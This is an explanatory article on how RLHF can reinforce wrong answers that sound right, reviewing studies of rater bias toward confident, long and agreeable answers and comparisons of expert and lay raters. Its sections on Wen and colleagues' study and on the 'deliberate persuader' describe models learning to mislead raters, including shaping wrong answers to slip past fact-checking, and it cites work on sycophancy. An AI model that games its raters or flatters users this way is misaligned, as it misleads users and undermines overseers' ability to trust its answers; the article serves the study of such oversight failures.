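# Can better human raters stop AI training from rewarding wrong answers that sound right?

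## How human ratings train a model and how rater errors are reinforced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people score highly. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use it mostly for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a reply is clear, helpful or tactful. Raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators, read a model's answers and say which of two they prefer, or whether a single answer is acceptable.

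When a rater picks a wrong answer because it sounds confident, training on that choice can make similar answers more common. A reinforced error is a mistake that raters approve and that training therefore makes more frequent. Most proposals for preventing these errors try to improve the rater. Whether that can work depends on how training uses ratings to change the model.

### From a choice to a changed model

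Suppose a user asks how many hours to leave between two doses of a painkiller, and the model writes two answers. Answer A gives the right interval in one line and suggests checking the leaflet. Answer B gives an interval that is too short, in three tidy paragraphs that express no doubt. A rater picks one, and this choice is called a pairwise preference. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer in such data need not be correct. It only has to look better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or a loss before training on it.

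Asking a person to judge every answer that a model produces during training would cost far too much. Developers therefore use the collected choices to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small added part, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

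$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. To fit the scores, the developer starts with the raters' choices and adjusts the scores until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct, so if 73 out of 100 raters had picked B, the wrong answer, the best-fitting scores would put B about one point above A. If only 55 had picked it, B would still score about 0.2 points higher.

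In the next stage, optimization, the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also limit how far the model drifts from its starting point because the score is, in Lambert's account, at best a proxy for what they want. Raters' bad choices affect more answers at this stage because the reward model has picked up features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. If raters preferred long, assured answers, it will tend to favor long, assured answers to questions that no rater has seen. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the rated pairs themselves, so it still depends on the raters' choices.

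### Correctness, ratings and the stand-in for ratings

The word "reward" covers several quantities that can diverge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, gives each its own symbol. R* is true correctness, which is what the developer wants. Establishing it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. R^human is the rating an individual person gives, usually under time pressure. R^train is a learned stand-in, and it is the score the algorithm increases.

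Better raters narrow the gap between R^human and R*, which comes from rater error, but not the gap between R^train and R^human, which comes from reward-model error. Some reward-model error would remain even if every rater were infallible, because a reward model can misjudge text unlike anything in its training data. Wen and colleagues regard this second kind of error as less harmful. They cite a summarization model, trained against an automatic score, whose summaries were so hard to read that anyone who looked at them could reject them. The problem is worse when the reward model has copied a weakness from the raters, because the score and the human rating can then rise together without any gain in correctness, and the raters who might have noticed the problem approve the answers instead.

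### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose a rater judges 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and accepts all the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. She has judged 88 percent of the answers correctly. Her false approval rate, which papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that she accepts as correct. Here it is 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. This rate is a better measure of reinforced errors than her overall accuracy, because training will reward the 12 wrong answers she accepted.

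How much harm the 12 wrongly accepted answers do depends on why they were accepted. If the cause was lapses of attention, equally likely on any wrong answer and independent between raters, the error is random and voting reduces it. A majority vote of three such raters would accept about 22 percent of the wrong answers, and a vote of nine about 10 percent. But if the 12 were the long, confident-sounding answers, and every rater accepts them for that reason, the error is systematic bias. Nine raters will then accept the same 12 answers, and the rate will stay at 30 percent however many more raters the developer hires.

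*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much RLHF data does not record genuine preferences, says averaging ratings is safe when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold reasonably stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Disagreement is then mostly random error. This does not apply to variation that follows the wording of an answer or the order of presentation, and a model should not learn from either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers assess legal work, warns that even close agreement can arise because raters have all converged on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

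Bias also gives the reward model a pattern to learn, because biased choices share a feature such as length or assertiveness (how certain an answer sounds, whether or not it is right). Random errors have no common feature, so they mainly shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad answers and usually don't change which score higher. If training on biased choices made 30 of the model's 40 wrong answers long and assured, the same raters would accept those 30. Their false approval rate would rise from 30 to 75 percent even though they were as careful as before.

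Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while AI-generated preference data is the reverse. This may be true as a comparison, but Lambert also lists several biases in human data. Raters give too much weight to an answer's opening words, verbosity, formatting and sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of truth). Verbosity and formatting are relatively easy to detect and correct during training. Sycophancy is harder, partly because the people who write rating instructions often do not think to mention it.

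### Blind selection and the deliberate persuader

The process described so far works even if the model has no information about its raters. In this process, called blind selection, training keeps what raters approved, and the errors they tend to miss accumulate, much as weekly mowing leaves a lawn full of low-growing weeds. A deliberate persuader, by contrast, is a person or system that knows or suspects that an answer is wrong and chooses its form to get the rater to accept it.

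Wen and colleagues make a related distinction based on developers' intent. They separate misleading behavior that developers did not intend from misleading behavior that experimenters deliberately induce through prompts, training data or rewards. A model instructed to deceive is a deliberate persuader, but a model trained in the ordinary way could in principle be either a product of blind selection or a system that has learned to represent its raters' weaknesses and use them.

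The difference matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose that nine of the 12 wrong answers that slipped through misstate a fact, while the other three mislead by leaving something out. A search tool that exposes the nine lowers the false approval rate from 30 percent to 7.5 percent. Under blind selection, that is a real gain. Further training will still favor misleading omissions, but it can only reinforce answers the model happens to write, and most of its errors may never take that form. A persuader with 40 wrong answers to defend would make as many of them as possible mislead by omission. A remedy's success on a sample of ordinary errors is therefore decent evidence of how well it works under blind selection, at least in the short run, but weak evidence of how well it works against an opponent that looks for what it misses.

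### Four remedies and two meanings of calibration

Domain experts may recognize mistakes that a layperson cannot. More time per item lets a rater follow an argument to its end instead of relying on a first impression. Fact-checking tools, such as a search engine or an AI assistant, give the rater evidence that the answer does not contain. Training or calibration is meant to change how raters use the information they already have.

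"Calibration" has two senses in this literature. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure raters are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated rater gives verdicts with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct. The other sense is agreement on a standard, which is the goal of frame-of-reference training. Raters score examples and compare their scores with agreed ones until they apply the scale in the same way. Lambert uses the word in roughly this second sense for the opening weeks of a data contract, when a developer and its supplier are still settling what they want from raters. Each kind of calibration can exist without the other. A team can agree perfectly on a standard that rewards the wrong thing, and a rater who is right only 60 percent of the time is well calibrated if she claims 60 percent confidence.

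### Where expertise counts

Hiring expert raters makes sense only if expertise can improve the judgments they are asked to make. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they report on facts that don't depend on the designers, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under authority, a representative group of raters settles a question because it has the standing to do so, somewhat like a small legislature.

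When raters judge whether a model has given the right dosage of a medicine, for example, Coyne treats their choices as evidence about a fact, so a pharmacist's choice should count for more than a passer-by's. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne leaves that choice mainly to the designers, who might use some evidence of what customers like. Judging offensiveness requires evidence about a community's standards, which a representative sample of people can usually supply without special credentials. The hardest case is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that the winner is a matter of fact but still assigns the choice to authority, because declining to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

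Coyne reports that when OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, it set a soft cut-off at 75 percent agreement with its own researchers. Agreement with researchers is the right test for judgments of tone, but for dosages it measures accuracy only to the extent that the researchers know the correct dose.

A single pairwise choice doesn't show which of these qualities the rater was judging. A rater who prefers answer B to the painkiller question may believe that its interval is correct or may simply like how it reads, and the same choice is recorded either way. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. This costs more, and Coyne leaves open how much weight each quality should carry when the scores are combined. But it would at least keep a pharmacist's judgment of the interval separate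 from judgments of the prose.

### Where human ratings still enter training

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses it alongside two other sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer automatically, for instance against a known solution, without a human rater. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria. An AI judge scores the answer on each criterion, and a program combines the scores. AI models also replace human raters in ordinary pairwise comparisons. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI preference at less than a cent.

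Developers still use human judgment to train models. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert reports that synthetic text has largely replaced human-written example answers, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed to establish the correct answers in evaluations and to do work at the edge of what models can do. Some research favors sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI. The mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is not public. Products also collect preferences by showing users two replies or a thumbs-up button, and some companies train on the results. Developers have not selected these users for expertise or trained them as raters.

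Ratings can also enter training through rubrics. Yang and colleagues describe rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, and recent work derives rubrics from preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does so for long research reports. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, generates five candidate rubrics by default for each rated pair and then checks whether a rubric supports the original choice. This check ties the rubric to human judgment, including its mistakes. If the rater chose a wrong answer for its confident tone, a rubric that would have exposed the error fails the check.

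## Experiments on confident, long and agreeable answers

Raters can have good reasons to prefer a style. Confident answers may be right more often than hesitant ones, and long answers may include more of what the user needs. A style correlation exists when raters tend to choose answers in a particular style, such as confident or long ones. A style bias is the narrower case in which style changes the ratings of equally correct answers. It produces reinforced errors when a wrong answer is more likely to be approved in one style than in another.

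Suppose a model writes 100 confident answers, 80 of them right, and 100 hesitant ones, 40 of them right. A rater who never makes a mistake accepts 80 of the confident answers and 40 of the hesitant ones. Her ratings correlate with confidence even though she has no bias. A second rater also accepts every right answer, but he lets through 10 of the 20 wrong confident answers and 6 of the 60 wrong hesitant ones. His false approval rate is 50 percent for confident answers and 10 percent for hesitant ones, so he is biased toward confidence. His totals, 90 and 46, look much like hers, so identifying his bias requires knowing which answers were right.

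Relying on confidence can mislead a rater even when confident answers are more likely to be correct. A third rater cannot check facts, so she accepts whatever sounds confident and rejects the rest. She judges 140 of the 200 answers correctly, which beats the 120 she would get by accepting everything, and her false approval rate is 25 percent. If training then makes every answer confident without making any more of them right, tone no longer helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. She accepts all 200, and her false approval rate rises to 100 percent.

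### Hidden instructions about tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an early experiment that varied tone and also measured correctness. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications, and answered how-to questions. Some prompts began with one of four instructions that raters never saw: be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; be authoritative and persuasive; use very simple language; or use very complex language. A baseline set had no such instruction. The models produced 1,500 answers in total.

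Hosking and colleagues recruited separate groups of crowdworkers through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. One group scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

An instruction about tone can also change how often a model is wrong, so the three researchers themselves labeled 300 answers for each error type. They call these labels a useful estimate of the true error rates, though not strictly unbiased. They also excluded answers marked as refusals, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent.

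| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers | Share of wrong answers crowdworkers must have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | at least 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | at least 76% |

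The last column follows from the other two. If 24.6 of every 100 assertive answers were wrong and crowdworkers flagged only 2.2, they missed at least 22.4 wrong answers. They may have missed more, because some of the answers they flagged may have been correct. If the ratio of flagged answers to actual errors had been the same for assertive answers as for cautious ones, crowdworkers would have flagged about 14 percent of the assertive answers.

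The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the apparent rise in true errors with assertiveness could be chance. It could also reflect content, since Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers counted about two thirds fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. Assertive answers would have to contain far fewer errors to justify that drop, and the researchers found no sign that they did.

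Crowdworkers also missed more inconsistencies when answers were assertive. Hosking and colleagues counted an answer as inconsistent if it misrepresented information in the request, such as a detail of the article it was summarizing. Crowdworkers marked 8.5 percent of cautious answers as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 14.6 percent. For assertive answers, the figures were 2.6 and 19.3 percent. A rater can find these errors by comparing the answer with text already on the screen, so lack of outside knowledge can't be the whole explanation, and a search engine would not obviously help.

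Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or good answers simply come across as assertive. The wording of their question makes this harder to tell, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is likely to be persuasive for reasons unrelated to tone.

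Crowdworkers scored complex answers higher, but this preference may have been partly justified. They reported almost the same rate of factual errors in complex and simple answers, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. A correlation between style and scores therefore doesn't by itself show that raters were misled. The evidence against assertiveness is stronger because crowdworkers reported fewer errors in more assertive answers, even though those answers did not contain fewer.

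### Attention, effort and first impressions

Hosking and colleagues tested for carelessness in an earlier experiment on 900 answers. Careless crowdworkers would be a simple explanation, and developers could fix that by hiring better ones. The researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written to a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97 percent of the time. That rules out widespread random clicking, but it doesn't show that raters checked facts, because they could spot a misplaced answer by skimming it.

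The error-marking instructions told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent under three minutes on a pair. In that time the rater had to read the prompt and both answers and make 14 separate judgments about errors, so even attentive raters may have verified very little.

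Raters also marked misplaced answers, which were written for a different prompt, as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Being misplaced does not make an answer less factual, and the instructions asked raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression early and let it influence each specific judgment. An assertive tone could work the same way, by improving the impression before the rater reaches the wrong claim.

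How a developer combines judgments from several raters also matters. In the 900-answer experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four judgments per answer and kept the most common verdict on each error. They used a similar procedure for the 1,500 answers. This rule discards an error that only one of four raters notices. It probably made the undercount larger at every level of assertiveness, but it doesn't explain why the undercount grew with assertiveness.

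Factual errors also had little influence on overall quality scores. In a regression that predicted the score from ten error types, refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters who checked for specific errors before scoring quality gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than raters who scored quality alone, which Hosking and colleagues treat as a priming effect. Asking raters to check for errors first is an easy way for developers to give correctness more weight, but it only works for errors that raters find.

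### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how often people prefer the longer of two answers. In 19,600 human comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering open-ended questions with web research, people preferred the longer answer in 55.7 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes stood in for ratings, the longer answer was preferred in 59.6 percent of pairs.

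Reward models turned this slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the WebGPT comparisons and had it score sets of eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. They then removed pairs of answers from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. Some of that loss may come from having less data, but much of what the original model had learned about human preferences appears to have been that people prefer longer answers. It learned little from most pairs, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer answer.

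These figures are correlations, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at errors. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers and found that 52 percent contained incorrect information and 77 percent were wordier.

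Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred the human answers overall, but chose ChatGPT's 35 percent of the time and missed misinformation in its answers 39 percent of the time. They said they sometimes preferred incorrect answers because they were thorough and used well-organized language. This suggests that some technical knowledge is not enough to prevent the mistake. But the group was small, and the answers differed in many ways besides length. In a separate analysis of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's language was also more formal and less negative than the language in human answers.

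In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length by rewriting answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 100 short questions. The researchers then had it lengthen each answer while changing nothing else, and shorten the lengthened version again. Raters compared these two rewrites, so any side effects of machine rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, could declare a tie, and had to explain their choice in writing.

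The majority of the three raters chose the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear winner. Individual preferences were weak, however. The agreement score that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters agreed on about 14 of those 89 pairs, fewer than the 22 or so expected if they had chosen at random. Reward models trained on existing preference data picked the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs. The gap between the raters' and the models' choices is reward-model error, which better raters would not directly remove.

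The two sets of results are compatible. In ordinary data, a longer answer often says more, while in the rewriting experiment most of the extra length was padding, which people did not like. Hosking and colleagues found something similar without rewriting answers. Quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Developers should worry about extra material that looks like substance, such as a plausible but invented detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test for this or check whether either version was correct, and a lengthened answer can contain new claims even when the instruction forbids them.

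A small qualitative study with newer models suggests how such material wins approval. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three members of their own research team evaluate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward length and the number of references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but Oliveira and colleagues judged that the longer answer was not proportionately better. The evaluators also marked down short answers that followed the prompt, such as one that named a single problem when asked for one.

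In the last round the researchers asked about things that did not exist, such as changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected, although all were academics who knew the purpose of the study. They also mixed up the criteria on their forms, for example by treating correctness as a matter of depth. Hosking and colleagues suspected a similar problem in crowdworkers, who may form an overall impression early. With so few evaluators and no controlled change of style, the study cannot show how large the effect is, but it is some evidence that a preference for long answers is not limited to crowdworkers or 2023 models.

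### Agreement with the user

The same rewriting method produced less worrying results for sycophancy among human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. One version of each answer validated the user's view and echoed their wording, and the other did neither. The majority of human raters preferred the agreeable version in about half of the pairs. Language models used as automated judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred it in roughly 75 to 85 percent.

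An even split is less reassuring than it sounds, because the raters were reading a stranger's question and the flattery was aimed at someone else. When people rate a chatbot's replies in their own conversations, the answer agrees or disagrees with them. An average of 50 percent can also hide differences between raters who like agreement and raters who dislike it. Here the three raters were unanimous on roughly 19 of the 85 pairs with a clear winner.

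It was also hard for agreement to be a mistake in this experiment, because questions such as whether modern art is lazy have no answer that a rater could look up. Sycophancy leads training to reward an error when the model confirms a user's false belief, such as a patient's belief that two medicines are safe together when they are not. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that optimizing a model for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness in favor of sycophancy. The even split in the opinion experiment does not contradict that finding, because raters never had to choose between a false answer that agreed with the user and a true one that did not.

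### Certain and hedged wording

If a model writes "probably" for answers that are right 70 percent of the time and "certainly" for answers that are right 99 percent of the time, its wording helps the reader decide what to check. Raters who preferred confident wording would then be choosing the more reliable answers, and their preference would need little correction.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested part of this assumption in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They distinguished a model's internal certainty, an estimate of how likely the model considers its answer to be correct, from its linguistic assertiveness, or how certain it sounds to readers. To measure assertiveness automatically, they collected human ratings of 800 texts from five sources and compared several scoring models against those ratings. They then examined the explanations models gave when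 judging political statements that professional fact-checkers had already assessed.

People's impressions of assertiveness agreed well with the automatic scores but correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty. When the model was unsure, it often wrote as if it were sure. The result comes from one field, political fact-checking, and internal certainty is not the same as correctness. But a reader can see only the wording, so the result weakens the argument that raters who trust a confident tone are picking up what the model "knows."

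Oliveira and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, who found that phrases such as "I am sure" significantly increased people's trust in an answer, as did longer explanations, even when they were less accurate. Someone might trust an answer and still find it unhelpful, so trust does not guarantee a high rating. But quality scores followed a similar pattern in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, where answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. Some of that penalty was fair, because a cautious answer that avoids the question is a poor answer. The instruction asked for defensiveness as well as uncertainty, so the experiment does not show how raters would treat a good answer with a single, well-placed hedge.

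### Holding correctness fixed

Large collections of ordinary ratings cannot separate these explanations. compar:IA, a public website run by the French government where people compare two anonymous models, had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the information is of similar quality, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference. They list it as a limitation and do not estimate its size. More votes would give a more precise measure of the correlation between these traits and winning, but would not show how much of it is bias.

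A style that people favor in ordinary answers can put them off when it is added by rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection of training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was labeled better 54.4 percent of the time. In the rewriting experiment, human majorities chose the version with jargon in only 20.9 percent of pairs. Jargon in ordinary answers probably accompanies things people value, such as detail or expertise, and they dislike it on its own. The two sets also had different questions and raters, so the comparison is inexact.

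In the training data, the labels favored structured answers, such as lists, over unstructured ones 65.5 percent of the time. This preference also held in the rewriting experiment, where the reward models chose the structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs and raters chose it about as often. The effect comes from style itself, but it is not necessarily an error, since a list can be easier to read. It would be harmful if lists also made raters less likely to notice a false item.

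Hosking and colleagues measured correctness, but their instructions changed the content of answers as well as the tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the content closer to constant but did not check whether it was true. In a more decisive experiment, researchers would write a cautious and an assertive version of each answer, both making the same known false claim, and show each rater only one version. The bias would be the difference in how often raters approved the two versions. The researchers would also need to test correct answers this way, because if an assertive tone raised approval of right and wrong answers equally, raters would have become more lenient without losing any ability to tell them apart. None of the newer studies by Bharadwaj, Oliveira or Termignon and their colleagues included this comparison, and the estimates for assertiveness still come from models released in 2023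 or earlier.

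## Studies comparing expert and lay raters

An expert may recognize a wrong claim that a layperson would accept, which lowers the false approval rate, and may also be less impressed by length or a confident tone. Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers about medicines, 20 of them polished and 20 plain. A layperson accepts 12 of the polished answers and 6 of the plain ones, a false approval rate of 45 percent. A pharmacist accepts 7 of the polished answers and 1 of the plain ones, a rate of 20 percent. The pharmacist makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but polish raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points for both of them. If training then makes all 40 answers polished, the layperson's rate rises to 60 percent and the pharmacist's to 35 percent.

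A full test would show experts and laypeople the same known errors written in different styles. Recent studies each do part of this. In most of them, the experts themselves decide which answers are bad, so the results are better evidence of how laypeople differ from experts than of how often experts are wrong.

### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had laypeople and clinically trained raters judge the same answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The rubric sorted nine behaviors into three groups: soothing, which comforts the user; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsement, which accepts the user's account of what happened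 and who was to blame, or intensifies the emotion. Endorsement is close to sycophancy. For example, if someone writes that a friend canceled dinner out of spite, a reply that treats the spite as a fact may feel supportive while confirming a guess about the friend's motive.

Two trained raters from a university counseling program independently coded 60 of the answers. The lay raters, 94 American adults on Prolific, coded those 60 and 30 others, with about three people per answer. Chi and colleagues counted a behavior as present when both trained raters had marked it, then compared that with the majority judgment of the lay raters. Sensitivity is the share of present behaviors that the lay majority detected, and specificity is the share of absent behaviors that it marked as absent.

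| Behavior | Lay sensitivity | Lay specificity | Agreement between the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The last column is a weighted kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Lay majorities missed 12 of the 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, even though the raters had a version of the rubric and had been asked to look for endorsement. If endorsement were always an error, that would be a false approval rate of 40 percent, although with so few cases the plausible range is 25 to 58 percent. But Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when the user really has been treated unfairly.

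The study can't show how often a trained rater would miss endorsement, because the two trained raters' scores were themselves the standard. Those two agreed only weakly, and a third counselor judged against the same standard would probably have missed some cases too. For endorsement, the averaged lay scores agreed with the averaged trained scores about as well (0.41) as the two trained raters agreed with each other (0.40), though averaging raises the lay figure by removing some individual differences. The gap between the groups is much clearer for soothing and reframing, where the trained raters largely agreed.

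Lay raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for answers with no assigned role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues treat the similar scores as a blind spot, because the friend endorsed more and reframed less. But these differences in behavior may have been too small to show up in the scores. Across all answers, the friend accepted the user's reading of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and the user's moral judgment 7 points more often. If a rater deducted a full point for each, the friend's average would fall by only about 0.2 points relative to the therapist's, and the researchers counted the two as equivalent if they were within half a point. The trained raters did not score helpfulness, so they might have liked the friend's answers just as much.

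### Medical questions and advice on digital abuse

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether models' explanations reflect what determined their answers. It also included a small comparison in which five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions from a Reddit forum. They rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

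| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (physicians; lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while laypeople found them comparably good. That holds for trust, where laypeople rated ChatGPT only 0.07 points above Claude, while physicians rated it 0.38 points more accurate. It does not hold for actionability (whether the answer gives clear steps to take), where laypeople ranked the models in the same order as physicians did, with a wide spread in scores. Laypeople may have been responding to completeness, which physicians also rewarded. Laypeople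 reversed the order on ease of understanding.

The study asked only the physicians about accuracy and only the laypeople about ease of reading, which limits what the comparison can show about expertise. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Training a model on lay ratings of clarity could therefore make it less accurate, even if laypeople never mistook a false claim for a true one. The physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 judgments. The study had no independent answer key, so the answers may have contained almost no invented facts, or the physicians may have missed them.

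Ordinary users sometimes know things that technical specialists do not. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners monitor or harass them through phones, trackers and online accounts. They found that 81 percent of the answers from four models were inaccurate, ineffective or incomplete. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recommended a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, but a VPN hides internet traffic from outsiders and does not stop spyware. The models left out a critical safety warning in 60 percent of answers.

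The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse and asked whether they could act on the advice. Some found the answers overwhelmingly long, so laypeople do not always favor length. Some also objected that the advice ignored the risk of escalation. A security specialist who knew how to remove a tracker might not consider how an abusive partner would react to finding it gone. A user can spot that danger and still not know that a VPN does nothing about spyware, so neither group should be treated as the expert on the whole answer.

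### Clinicians' preferences and their own safety scores

A much larger set of expert judgments comes from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare AI models' answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 preferences from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead someone or was unsafe. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

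For 5,168 comparisons, they could check each clinician's preference against the same clinician's scores for both answers.

| Preferred answer's score, compared with the rejected answer's | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's. When clinicians scored one answer as more accurate, they preferred it about 97 percent of the time. When they scored one as more harmless, they preferred it 93 percent of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the preferred answer scored no higher on a given criterion in 39 to 46 percent of comparisons, but nearly all of those are ties. A clinician who picks the clearer of two equally accurate answers has not made a mistake. In 19.8 percent of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

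The 2.1 percent measures how often clinicians contradicted themselves, so it is not a false approval rate either. A clinician who overlooks a false claim in a fluent answer can both prefer that answer and score it high for accuracy. A good first impression may also raise every score, as Hosking and colleagues suspected among crowdworkers. Both effects would make the clinicians look more consistent without making them right more often.

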